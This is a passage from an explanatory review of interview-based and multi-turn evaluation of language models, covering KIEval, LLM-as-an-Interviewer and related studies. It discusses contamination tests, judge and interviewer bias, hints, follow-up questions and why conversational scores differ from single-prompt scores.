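| Llama 2 70B | 70.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Yi-6B | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 72.4 |
| MPT-7B | 36.8 | 62.2 |

GPT-3.5 leads Llama 2 70B by only 2 points on the benchmarks but by 11 in the interviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with short answers understate how far apart the models are. The wider gap may instead arise because GPT-3.5 comes from the same company as the interviewer and judge. However, when the same release of GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on the AlpacaEval test, Llama 2 70B had a higher win rate than GPT-3.5 (92.7% against 81.7%).

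Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has the highest benchmark accuracy of the seven but only the fourth-highest interview score. The contrast is sharpest on C-Eval, where it scores 71.5% to GPT-3.5's 50.8% on the benchmark but 55.6 to GPT-3.5's 83.3 in the interview. Yu and colleagues suspect contamination. They may be right, but a model trained on a lot of Chinese text could also do well on a Chinese exam without contamination and still be poor at conversation.

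To check the judge's scores, three people scored replies from 100 sets of conversations. The judge's overall scores correlated at 0.81 with the average human score. GPT-4 with the prompt from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models, reached 0.52, and the best measure based on overlapping words reached 0.28.

This is a good result, with some qualifications. All three annotators co-wrote the paper, although they had not seen the models' outputs before. They followed KIEval's scoring guide, which gave its judge an advantage over the MT-Bench prompt. They scored single rounds, so the 0.81 is little evidence about the weighting or the stopping rule. Above all, they read conversations that GPT-4 had already led, so they could confirm that the scores fitted the replies, but not that another interviewer would have got similar replies.

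In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues tested the weighting and the stopping rule. With both in place, the correlation with human scores was 0.77. It fell to 0.73 with equal weights, to 0.74 without early stopping and to 0.69 with both changes. These differences are small for 100 sets of conversations, and the evidence for early stopping is weaker than the evidence for weighting. When Yu and colleagues compared only the order of the scores, removing early stopping lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.75.

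### Models that had seen the test

The strongest evidence for KIEval comes from models that Yu and colleagues contaminated on purpose. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. One version never saw the ARC-Challenge test questions. Another saw them with their answers during fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to users, and a third saw them during an earlier stage of training on plain text. (Kim and colleagues later tackled contamination by rewriting the benchmark questions.)

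| Test questions in training | Benchmark accuracy (%) | KIEval score | Accuracy | Relevance | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 70.6 |
| During fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 57.7 |
| During earlier training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 49.0 |

Cheating raised benchmark scores by up to 24 points but did not raise interview scores. This is partly because the interview gives no marks for the benchmark answer, and partly because knowing that answer didn't help with the follow-up questions.

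It is less clear why the contaminated models did worse than the clean one, since memorising answers shouldn't remove knowledge. Their conciseness and relevance fell more than their accuracy, and the judge's reasons for ending their interviews show that they tended to wander off topic and repeat themselves. The extra training may have damaged their ability to hold a conversation. Training a fourth version on similar questions from outside the test would have shown whether the test questions contributed to the drop.

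High benchmark accuracy with a low interview score is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but not proof. Poor conversational training could produce the same pattern, and may fully explain Yi-6B's result. The pattern is still a useful warning sign because checking for it requires only the examinee's replies. Two existing detection methods, which measure how predictable the test questions are to the model, detected the contamination from the earlier training stage but missed it in the fine-tuned version.

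Yu and colleagues also trained the clean version on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, paired with GPT-4's answers. The trained model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5.

That last drop may not mean much. The clean model scored 62.6 before this training but 66.3 in the first experiment. The standard chat version of Llama 2 7B also has two different scores on ARC-Challenge, 74.4 and 77.9. Yu and colleagues used a fixed random seed and don't explain these differences, which could come from a different selection of questions. A gap of three or four points between two KIEval scores is therefore too small to rely on, but the drops of 10 and 15 points in the first experiment are much larger.

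### Changing the judge but not the interviewer

In one small experiment, Yu and colleagues used the separation of roles to replace GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge of three examinees on ARC-Challenge.

| Examinee | GPT-4 as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 |

Both judges ranked the three models in the same order. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the two judges' scores, but this comes from 18 pairs of scores, six for each model. It partly reflects agreement that, for example, Llama 2 70B is long-winded. Three models are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the judge changes.

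Claude was the more lenient judge. Its score was 3 points higher than GPT-4's for GPT-3.5 and 17 points higher for Llama 2 7B. GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2 70B shrank from 11.4 points under GPT-4 to 2.3 under Claude. The smaller lead could mean that GPT-4 had favoured a related model, but it could also result from Claude's leniency alone, because scores so close to 100 leave little room for a lead. A stricter judge from a third company would have been more informative.

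KIEval's judge rereads the growing conversation and its own comments in every round, and it accounts for about three quarters of the text that GPT-4 processes. Compared with running new interviews, adding a judge to mark old transcripts therefore saves only the remaining quarter and the computation needed to run the examinee.

The first judge also affects what a second judge can mark. If the first ends an interview after two rounds, the second has only two replies to mark, even if it would have let the examinee continue. To compare judges fairly, an evaluator would have to turn off early stopping or use a fixed rule to decide when to stop.

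The larger gap concerns the interviewer. GPT-4 conducted every interview, and Yu and colleagues never tried a different interviewer with the same judge. Their results therefore can't show how much GPT-3.5's lead, or any other score, depends on GPT-4's choice of questions.

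## LLM-as-an-Interviewer: hints, follow-ups and the choice of interviewer

In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, which Kim and colleagues released in December 2024 and published in July 2025, the interviewer rewrites each benchmark question before asking it, tells the examinee when an answer is wrong, and gives it a hint. KIEval's interviewer opens with the public version of the question, and it has to stay neutral and may not teach. Kim and colleagues compared three models as possible interviewers, chose GPT-4o for its accuracy, and tested six models on reasoning, factuality and following instructions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but most of the effects below come from the procedure and would arise with newer models too.

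### From the seed question to the follow-up

The interviewer first rewrites the seed question, so that an examinee that has memorised the original can't just repeat the answer. It then grades the examinee's reply. If the reply is wrong, the interviewer gives a hint without revealing the solution, and the examinee tries again. The interviewer then asks a follow-up question. The results on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, cover up to three attempts at each problem.

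Suppose a seed question asks how many divisors 72 has, and the interviewer changes the number to 360, which is 2³ × 3² × 5. The examinee multiplies the exponents and answers 6. The interviewer says this is wrong and asks whether a divisor has to contain all three primes. The examinee then allows each exponent to be zero as well, and corrects its answer to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. As a follow-up, the interviewer asks how many of those divisors are even. The right answer is 18, because the exponent of 2 has to be at least one.

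The algorithm printed in Kim and colleagues' paper ends the interview as soon as an answer is correct, but in their description the interviewer then asks follow-up questions. The description must be the accurate one, since the results include follow-up scores after correct answers. Anyone who rebuilt the method from the printed algorithm alone would not test how an examinee builds on a correct answer.

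Each interview yields a score for the first answer, scores for the later attempts and a score for the follow-up. Kim and colleagues present these together in an "Interview Report", which also gives examples of the examinee's strengths and weaknesses. It makes sense to keep the scores separate because they measure different things and can rank the same models differently, as in the MATH results.

The number of model calls in an interview depends on how well the examinee does. If every step takes a separate call, an examinee that answers correctly on the first attempt needs six: the rewrite, the answer, the grade, the follow-up, the second answer and its grade. Each failed attempt adds a hint, a new answer and a new grade, for a maximum of 12 calls. GPT-3.5 solved 8.2% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and 34.6% within three, so it needed about 11 calls per problem. A model that solves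 80% on the first attempt would need about 7. Evaluators can save a few calls by rewriting each question once and giving the same version to every examinee, which also makes the first attempt a fairer comparison.

### How often the interviewer is wrong

Human checks of the three candidate interviewers found the following shares of acceptable output.

| Interviewer | Rewritten questions (%) | Feedback (%) | Follow-up questions (%) |
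|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.0 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 58.1 | 62.0 |

All three models did worst at feedback, probably because an interviewer can write questions about what it knows, but to give feedback it has to find the mistake in whatever reasoning the interviewee used. GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-70B was also widest on feedback, at 12.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B's feedback was wrong 41.9% of the time, about three times as often as GPT-4o's.

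Even GPT-4o's error rates add up over an interview. If the three rates in the table apply to an interview with one hint and one follow-up, GPT-4o gets all three steps right between 69.1% and 85.8% of the time. The figure is lowest if no two errors ever fall in the same interview, and highest if every faulty interview includes faulty feedback. The range for Llama-3.1-70B is 42.5% to 73.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B gets all three steps right at most 58.1% of the time.

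These figures justify choosing GPT-4o over the two Llama models, but they don't establish that it treats examinees equally, because an average error rate doesn't show which examinees the errors affect. GPT-4o was also one of the six examinees, so it interviewed itself.

### Why clustered errors survive averaging

The interviewer's accuracy fell by only 1.6% and 4% over later turns. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors clustering within interviews. If GPT-4o's 14.2% error rate for feedback applied independently to every turn, the share of interviews without a feedback error would drop from 85.8% after one turn to 73.6% after two and 63.2% after three. Clustering keeps that share much higher because later errors tend to occur in interviews that already have one.

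That leaves more transcripts usable, but it makes the remaining errors more harmful. One obvious effect is lower precision, which more interviews can fix. Suppose a researcher checks three pieces of feedback in each of 100 interviews, and errors in the same interview have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula used earlier for the effective number of judges on a panel, the 300 checks carry as much information as about 115 independent ones.

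More interviews don't help if the interviewer's errors cluster around certain kinds of problem or answer. In an invented example, two examinees each solve 80 of 100 problems at the first attempt. Good hints fix half of the remaining failures, and bad hints fix none. The interviewer is unreliable only on geometry.

| Examinee | Failures in geometry | Other failures | Problems fixed by hints | Final score |
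|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at geometry | 12 | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| Weak at algebra | 2 | 18 | 9 | 89 |

The interviewer causes the entire five-point gap. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions, the margin of error would be smaller, but the gap would still be five points. If the same number of bad hints fell at random across all the failures, both examinees would gain equally on average.

An unusual but correct solution could cause the same trouble. If the interviewer misreads one way of solving a problem, it will misread it again in the next round, and this will mostly affect the examinees that solve problems that way. Evaluators should therefore break down the human checks by topic and by examinee. An overall figure of 85.8% could be the average of one examinee that got sound feedback almost every time and another that got bad feedback a quarter of the time.

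### Hints change the ranking on MATH

GPT-3.5 rose from 0.082 at the first attempt to 0.346 at the third. Llama-3.1-70B overtook Qwen-math, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from fourth place to last, even though its score could not fall, since models retry only the problems they failed. GPT-3.5 started below Llama-3.1-8B and finished above it, so Llama-3.1-8B must have gained less than GPT-3.5 did.

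Two quantities determine the score after hints. If an examinee solves a share *s* of the problems at once, and each hint fixes a share *r* of the problems still unsolved, its score after two hints is

$$S_3 = 1 - (1-s)(1-r)^2$$

For GPT-3.5 this gives an *r* of about 0.16 per hint. A model that starts at 0.60 and fixes 10% of its failures per hint reaches 0.68 after two hints, while one that starts at 0.50 and fixes 30% reaches 0.76. This may be how Qwen-math lost its lead to Llama-3.1-70B, if training on mathematics made it better at solving problems but worse at using corrections. That weakness would matter in a tutoring system but would matter little in a program that gets only one attempt.

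Some of the improvement would have happened without any hint, because a model that answers with some randomness can succeed on another try. GPT-3.5's average chance of solving a problem was 8.2%. If every problem had that same chance, three independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.918³ = 22.6% of problems. This is the upper limit for retrying alone, because when the chances differ between problems, extra attempts add nothing on those the model always or never solves. GPT-3.5 reached 34.6%, so at least 12 points must have come from the feedback, apart from sampling error and mistakes in grading.

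"Feedback" here still combines a verdict that the answer was wrong, which lets the examinee rule that answer out, with a hint. A comparison group that is told only "that is wrong, try again" would separate the effects of the two. The difference matters for bias because every interviewer that grades correctly gives the same verdict, but the hint depends on the interviewer's ability and wording. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, and GPT-4o's explanations may suit GPT-3.5 better than they suit Llama-3.1-8B. It's equally possible that GPT-3.5 was better at using hints. Repeating the interviews with an equally accurate interviewer from another company would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

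Giving hints only after wrong answers also hides how easily an examinee gives up a right one. When Shi and colleagues repeated all the questions after giving suggestions, Qwen3 changed enough right answers to wrong ones on MultiHop-RAG to cancel much of its gain, and it finished at 70.07%. It would have reached 81.14% if it had retried only the questions it got wrong and corrected the same ones. A model that changes its answer whenever someone prompts it looks good under the rule that Kim and colleagues use, because it never gets the chance to abandon a correct answer.

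Hints changed the order of the models on MATH more than they narrowed the spread of their scores. The standard deviation of the six models' scores was 0.170 under ordinary LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, 0.144 on the first attempt in the interview, 0.147 on the second and 0.134 on the third. These figures are recalculated from the scores, because the standard deviations printed with the results don't match them. With only six models, the difference of 0.01 between the first and third attempts is too small to mean much.

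The first-attempt score depends least on the interviewer, but no single attempt gives the "true" ranking. The third-attempt score is also worth reporting, along with the interviewer's name.

### Follow-ups after right and wrong answers

As an examinee on MATH, GPT-4o answered 99% of follow-up questions correctly when it had solved the main problem and 17% when it had not. Most of this difference is unsurprising, because a follow-up usually needs the same knowledge as the main problem. For example, an examinee that still answers that 360 has six divisors is unlikely to count the even ones correctly.

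The split does mean that the average follow-up score adds little information about GPT-4o. If the model solves a share *p* of the main problems, its average on the follow-ups is

$$F = 0.99p + 0.17(1-p) = 0.17 + 0.82p$$

A model that solves 60% of the main problems averages 66% on the follow-ups, and one that solves 80% averages 83%. Follow-up scores mostly repeat the main score. For any main score between 50% and 90%, the correlation between success on a problem and success on its follow-up is about 0.85, so the two questions together provide about as much information as 1.08 independent questions. Adding the two scores would count nearly the same success twice and make the result look more precise than it is.

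The follow-up can still add information in the exceptional cases where an examinee solves a problem and then fails the follow-up. Such an examinee may have recalled a method without understanding it, which is what KIEval was built to detect. On MATH, GPT-4o failed the follow-up after only 1% of its correct answers. Either it understood nearly everything it solved, or the follow-ups were too easy to expose the gaps. GPT-4o also wrote these questions, and it is unlikely to have asked itself about something it didn't know.

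The examinees did not get the same follow-ups either. When GPT-4o was the examinee, 54 of 80 follow-ups built on its previous answer, compared with 44 of 80 for Qwen. That difference could easily be chance, but more than half of each model's follow-ups depended on what it had just said. If both models started from the same 80 seed questions, at most 26 of these led to follow-ups that were independent of the previous answer for both models.

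This weakens any comparison of follow-up scores between models. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 60%. A may know more, or the interviewer may have given A routine extensions because its solutions were tidy, and asked B to justify hard steps because its solutions were muddled. The bias could also run the other way, if the interviewer follows good answers with harder questions and bad ones with simple checks of the basics. The interviewer picks the difficulty without a written rule, so an evaluator can't correct for it afterwards in the way Shi and colleagues try to with their weights.

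Splitting the follow-up scores by whether the main answer was correct, as in the figures of 0.99 and 0.17, removes only part of the problem. It stops a model with more correct main answers from getting credit for them again in the follow-ups. But two models that both failed a problem may have failed in different ways and so received different follow-ups. Selection can also bias the comparison, because a weak model solves mainly easy problems. Its follow-ups after correct answers then concern easy topics, while a strong model also gets follow-ups on hard ones. The weak model could therefore match the strong one in the "after a correct answer" column without knowing as much.

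Asking every model some identical follow-ups as well would provide a common measure. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) uses this approach in interviews with people. Without a common measure, the follow-ups are best read as a description of where a single model can and can't extend its answers.

### Rewriting questions against contamination

To test the protection against contamination, Kim and colleagues compared the scores of contaminated and clean models before and after rewriting. The score of the contaminated version of OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 0.69 to 0.12, and clean models also lost points.

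The 57-point fall is far too large for faulty rewriting to explain. If 10.5% of GPT-4o's rewritten questions are flawed and an examinee gets all of those wrong, a score of 0.69 would drop to about 0.62. Most of OLMoE's gain from seeing the test evidently depended on the original questions, rather than on a method it could apply to new versions.

The clean models' score drops are harder to interpret. The rewritten questions may be more difficult than the originals, and some are flawed. If either explains the drops, the rewriting has only produced a harder or noisier test. But popular benchmarks are so widely copied that a "clean" model may have seen the original questions even if nobody deliberately trained it on them. In that case, the clean models are partly contaminated too, and their score drops are evidence that the rewriting works.

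A fall in score after rewriting therefore does not prove contamination in a model with an unknown history. An evaluator also needs to know how far a comparable clean model falls on the same questions, and the estimate still depends on how the two falls are compared. Suppose a clean model drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and a suspect one from 0.60 to 0.20. Subtracting the clean model's 10-point loss from the suspect model's 40-point loss attributes 30 points to memorisation. But if rewriting halves any score achieved without memorisation, the suspect model should have fallen to 0.30 anyway, and only the remaining 10 points suggest memorisation.

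It is easier to check whether rewriting makes the test fair again, because that doesn't require explaining why any model's score fell. If contaminated and clean versions of the same model score about the same on the rewritten questions, seeing the originals no longer gives an advantage. OLMoE's 0.12 suggests that any remaining advantage is small. KIEval's contaminated models, by contrast, scored well below the clean version, possibly because the extra training had harmed their ability to converse. A rewritten mathematics problem with a definite answer is less exposed to that side effect than a long discussion that is also graded on relevance and conciseness.

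The protection wears off if evaluators publish their rewritten questions, since the next generation of models may train on them too. Writing new versions for each round of testing avoids this, but scores are then no longer strictly comparable between rounds.

### Longer answers and repeated runs

Kim and colleagues also claim that interviewing reduces verbosity bias. The correlation between an answer's length and its score started at 0.371 and weakened over the turns. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.371 means that length accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores.

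The decline is encouraging but weak evidence about bias. Part of the initial correlation may reflect a legitimate preference for thorough answers. The set of answers also changes between turns, because only examinees that failed try again. If short answers failed more often, the later attempts come mostly from examinees that write briefly. Lengths then vary less, which lowers the correlation even if the judge's preference for length stays the same. Running the padding test from *Judging the Judges* at the first turn and again at a later one would measure that preference directly.

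Interviewing should still bring some improvement. A judge that sees only one answer may treat length as a sign of knowledge. An interviewer can ask about a missing step, which an examinee that has been padding its answers then has to supply.

The other claimed advantage is consistency across runs, but the results were mixed because repeated runs varied more on hard problems. Any method that allows retries should show this pattern, by simple probability. The table shows the standard deviation of an examinee's score on one problem, assuming the score is either 0 or 1 and the attempts are independent.

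| Chance of success per attempt | Standard deviation with one attempt | Chance of success within three attempts | Standard deviation with three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Retries make results more consistent on problems the examinee solves fairly often, because it can recover from an unlucky slip. They make results less consistent when the chance of success is below about 0.32, because an almost certain failure becomes an uncertain outcome. Hints shift this threshold by raising the chance of success on later attempts, and the interviewer's random choice of wording adds further variation.

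The steadying effect is therefore greatest on the problems that are least useful for separating strong models. To separate them, evaluators need problems that these models often fail, and they have to repeat an interview with retries most on those problems.

### When GPT-4o interviews GPT-4o

In the December 2024 abstract, Kim and colleagues said that the method also addresses "self enhancement bias", another name for self-preference. The published abstract mentions verbosity bias and inconsistency across runs instead, and they discuss self-preference in an appendix.

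On MATH, self-preference in marking should be small because a definite final answer leaves little room for a judge's preferences. But the interviewer could still favour its own model in other ways, even with an answer key for the seed questions. GPT-4o rewrites the questions and may phrase them in a way that is easier for GPT-4o to interpret. It also writes the hints and follow-ups, which could favour GPT-4o too.

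Swapping the interviewer would provide a direct test. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each interview both themselves and the other on the same seed questions. Write *S* with the examinee first and the interviewer second, with G for GPT-4o and L for Llama. Then

$$D = (S_{GG} - S_{LG}) - (S_{GL} - S_{LL})$$

is the amount by which GPT-4o's lead grows when GPT-4o conducts the interviews. If GPT-4o leads by 10 points as its own interviewer and by 4 points when Llama asks the questions, *D* is 6. The subtraction removes both the difference in ability and the difference in severity. It can't show which of the two interviewers is responsible, since 6 points could come from GPT-4o favouring itself, from Llama favouring itself, or from some of each. A third interviewer from another company would help to locate the bias.

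This test would be hard to run with these models because it needs two interviewers of similar accuracy. In the human checks, Llama-3.1-70B's feedback was wrong 26.5% of the time, nearly twice GPT-4o's rate, and no other candidate in the comparison by Kim and colleagues was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o. Bad hints do the most harm when an examinee has many failures left to fix, so part of *D* could reflect poor interviewing rather than favouritism.

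## Live questioning compared with a fixed script

An evaluator can also have the interviewer ask every examinee the same questions in the same order, regardless of their answers. If the scores matched those from live questioning, live questioning would not be worth its added cost and risk of bias.

Early answers can change later scores in three ways. An examinee can build on its own mistake, the interviewer can respond to the mistake with a different question, and a judge that has read the whole transcript can mark later answers down because of the mistake. A fixed script prevents only the interviewer from changing its questions. The examinee still sees its earlier answers, and the judge may see them too. To rule out those effects, an evaluator has to ask each question in a new conversation and show the judge one answer at a time.

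Scripted questions can also stop making sense. In the interview about the divisors of 360, a scripted follow-up about "those 24 divisors" would reveal the answer to an examinee that had just said 6. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) compared several ways to handle this problem for systems that answer a series of questions about a text. Replacing a system's earlier answers with the correct ones keeps the conversation coherent, but the resulting scores agreed least with human evaluation, and this was the only method that ranked the systems differently from people. Rewriting the questions generally worked better, though agreement with people stayed below 70%.

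### Replaying a conversation

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) directly compares live and scripted modes. It tests models as interpreters between two people who don't share a language. In scripted mode, both people's lines are fixed in advance, so a bad translation can't change what anyone says next. In live mode, other models play the two people, and each replies to the translation it received. A judge then checks every translated turn against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

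Haznitrama and Oh ran both modes with two interpreters, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-Flash, on six language pairs. Four of the 12 differences between the modes were statistically significant, and all four favoured live conversation. They conclude that a replayed transcript captures most of what a live simulation measures, at a fraction of the cost.

Live conversation scored higher, which is odd because a mistranslation can disrupt what follows only in that mode. But the two modes used different conversations, and the live ones may have been easier to translate. The criteria also differed. Some live conversations followed an outline, while others ran freely and got their criteria only afterwards. The free conversations scored higher in nine of 12 cases, which the researchers partly attribute to this difference in criteria. The eight non-significant differences don't prove that the modes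 are equivalent, since each comparison had only 73 to 89 live conversations.

The larger problem for interviews is that the simulated speakers weren't testing the interpreter. They just carried on talking, whereas an interviewer that spots a weak answer can pursue it. Earlier turns also mattered little to the task, since showing them to Flash-Lite raised its score by only 0.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the language pair. The study is a good argument for replaying transcripts when each turn can largely stand alone, but follow-up questions rarely can.

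### Why single-turn and multi-turn scores differ

Many studies compare scores from conversations with scores from single prompts, but the two kinds of test often differ in other ways too. Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-Flash scored about 16 points higher in Haznitrama and Oh's scripted conversations than on the matching single-turn tests. To find out why, the researchers built Indonesian–Korean conversations whose opening line was also an item in the single-turn test.

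Most of the apparent benefit of conversation came from how the researchers had written the test. A conversation's opening line has no earlier turns to affect its score, yet it scored 22 to 24 points higher under the multi-turn criteria than the same item had in the single-turn test. Under the single-turn criteria, the difference shrank to a few points. Single-turn items had 16.2 criteria on average, while conversational turns had only 5.5, and the procedure for writing the shorter lists skipped a step of analysis. These results come from a pilot with only five conversations per system. In a larger run of about 125 per system, with more thorough multi-turn criteria, a gap of 6 to 9 points remained, which Haznitrama and Oh suspect comes from easier turns.

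Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction with *DistressBench*, which tests how 25 models respond to people who are suicidal or harming themselves. The models averaged 0.685 on the 419 multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on the 299 single-turn ones. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and finalised the marking criteria. In the multi-turn tasks, nearly all of which have three user messages, those messages stay fixed while the model writes all its own replies. A check beforehand made sure that the messages would still be plausible after different replies. The judges see the whole conversation but mark only the last reply.

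Rein and colleagues do not attribute this gap to the earlier turns. The multi-turn tasks may be harder in themselves, and their criteria may demand more. The scored reply also follows context the model itself created, which could well contribute to the gap, but the comparison can't separate this from the other two explanations because the single-turn tasks are different.

The marking rule, which counts only the last reply, also affects scores. In 21% of the sampled multi-turn cases where a model had recognised the crisis but missed some required help, the model had offered a route to help in an earlier reply and left it out of the last one. Counting a criterion as met if any reply met it would credit another 13.5% of criteria. Single-turn tasks have only one reply and can't gain from this change, so it might reverse the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores. Clinicians' marks agreed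 better with the last-reply rule, but the clinicians had been told to mark the last reply.

The researchers also tried to measure directly whether replies got worse from turn to turn. They withdrew the measure because the clinicians' agreement on individual turns was only about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the last replies in the same conversations was 0.64. If experts can't agree on which turn went wrong, there is no reliable way to check a model judge's verdict on that question.

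### The same task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, avoided the problem of unmatched tasks by presenting the same instruction in several ways. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and in later messages gives his target, how fast he works and how fast the snowballs melt. Another version lists the same information as bullet points in a single prompt, to check that the rewording hasn't lost any of it.

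Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the bulleted version scored 95.1% of what the original instruction scored. The conversational version scored 39% below the original on average, even though a model could answer several times and the conversation stopped as soon as an answer was correct. The rewording therefore accounts for little of the loss.

Much of the drop was a loss of consistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) with its bad ones (its 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than on the original instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. With a single prompt, turning off random word sampling reduced that gap to 2.8 points for GPT-4o, but in conversation about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's sampling was off too. A single interview is therefore a much noisier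 measurement than a single benchmark answer.

The 39% drop is a poor estimate of how much an interview would lower an examinee's score, though. Laban and colleagues don't tell the model that more information is coming, and guessing at missing details is at least an attempt to be useful. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drop comes from a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a lack of ability. An interviewer normally asks complete questions, which leaves less room for such a mismatch.

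*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that make sense on their own. The researchers took single prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and put related questions and answers in front of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's reply in conversation with the same model's reply to the question alone. If the conversation made no difference, each kind of reply would win half the time. The researchers also measured how often each kind of reply beat GPT-4's answer to the single prompt, and the last column of the table shows how that win rate changes in conversation.

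| Model | Conversational reply beats its own single-prompt reply (%) | Change in win rate against GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | −5.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | −7.7 |

The two columns are not fully consistent. GPT-5 Nano's conversational reply loses to its single-prompt reply 59% of the time, yet the two replies do equally well against GPT-4. Length may be the reason, because the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for it, while the comparison of a model with itself uses plain win rates. A model that has already covered much of a topic may reasonably write a shorter reply, and a judge biased toward longer replies would then mark it down. The safest conclusion is that conversation clearly hurt Olmo 3.1 and probably hurt GPT-5 Chat, and that its effect on the others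 could be small.

### The effect of an examinee's own answers

In the TURNWISE conversations, GPT-4 wrote the earlier answers, so the scores in the table can't reflect the tested model's own earlier mistakes. When Graf and colleagues used answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by no more than two points. This result is reassuring but limited, because all six are variants of one small model and the last question never depended on the earlier answers.

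Laban and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect when it does. In one variant, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in a single prompt. Something in the preceding conversation lowered its score by 14 points, even though the last message contained all the information. The cause could be the model's own earlier attempts or just the longer text.

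*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, first by repeating the comparison with newer models. Scores still fell when the test moved from a single prompt to a conversation, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Some of the apparent improvement in models since 2025 must come from the set-up, because GPT-4o appears in both studies and its loss fell from 28 points to 19 even though the model was of the same generation.

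The researchers then replayed each finished conversation, keeping the user's messages unchanged but replacing every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Its average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovers about a seventh of the average loss. Shorter text doesn't explain the improvement, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies produced practically the same gain as the short version (6.8 against 6.9 points, on a subset of 264 conversations).

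The average gain of 2.7 points combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that require calls to software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it needs correcting. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points without its earlier replies, while the other four models gained. An examinee's earlier replies can therefore change a ranking even if their average effect is close to zero.

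Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly, although the model had done well on the single prompt, and replaced one reply at a time. For tasks marked right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected failures and tried about six replacements in each, and some failures would have become successes on a plain rerun. If an unchanged conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding when rerun, six independent attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time. Rerunning the conversations unchanged would show how much of the 48.4% is due to chance. The 2.7-point average doesn't have this problem, because it includes conversations that went well.

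In everyday use, earlier replies may matter less. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models continue real conversations between people and chatbots, with and without the chatbot's earlier replies. Quality was often about the same, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages needed no context at all. In some cases, the earlier replies made the new ones worse. When one user asked for code that used a different method of mapping data, the model carried over a setting that suited only the old method. Such errors are probably more likely in interviews, because follow-up questions deliberately build on what the examinee has said.

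### What the judge reads

Huang and colleagues' results also depended on how much of the conversation was given to the judge, GPT-5. With the full conversation, it rated replies written without the chatbot's earlier turns modestly worse than replies written with them, but with only the user's messages, it often rated the two about even. The full conversation may have led the judge to favour replies that resembled the earlier ones, or it may have exposed real inconsistencies with them. To tell which, people would need to grade the same replies under both conditions.

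An evaluator who scores only whole conversations can't tell whether a change in score comes from the examinee's performance or from how the judge reads the transcript. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) had 12 models act as therapists for a simulated patient, and a judge scored each session as a whole. Scores fell in longer sessions. The therapist may have got worse, but a longer transcript also gives the judge more chances to find a fault. Evaluators can't always avoid this uncertainty, because much of a therapy session's value lies in how it develops, which is a good reason to judge it as a whole.

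### Swapping the history

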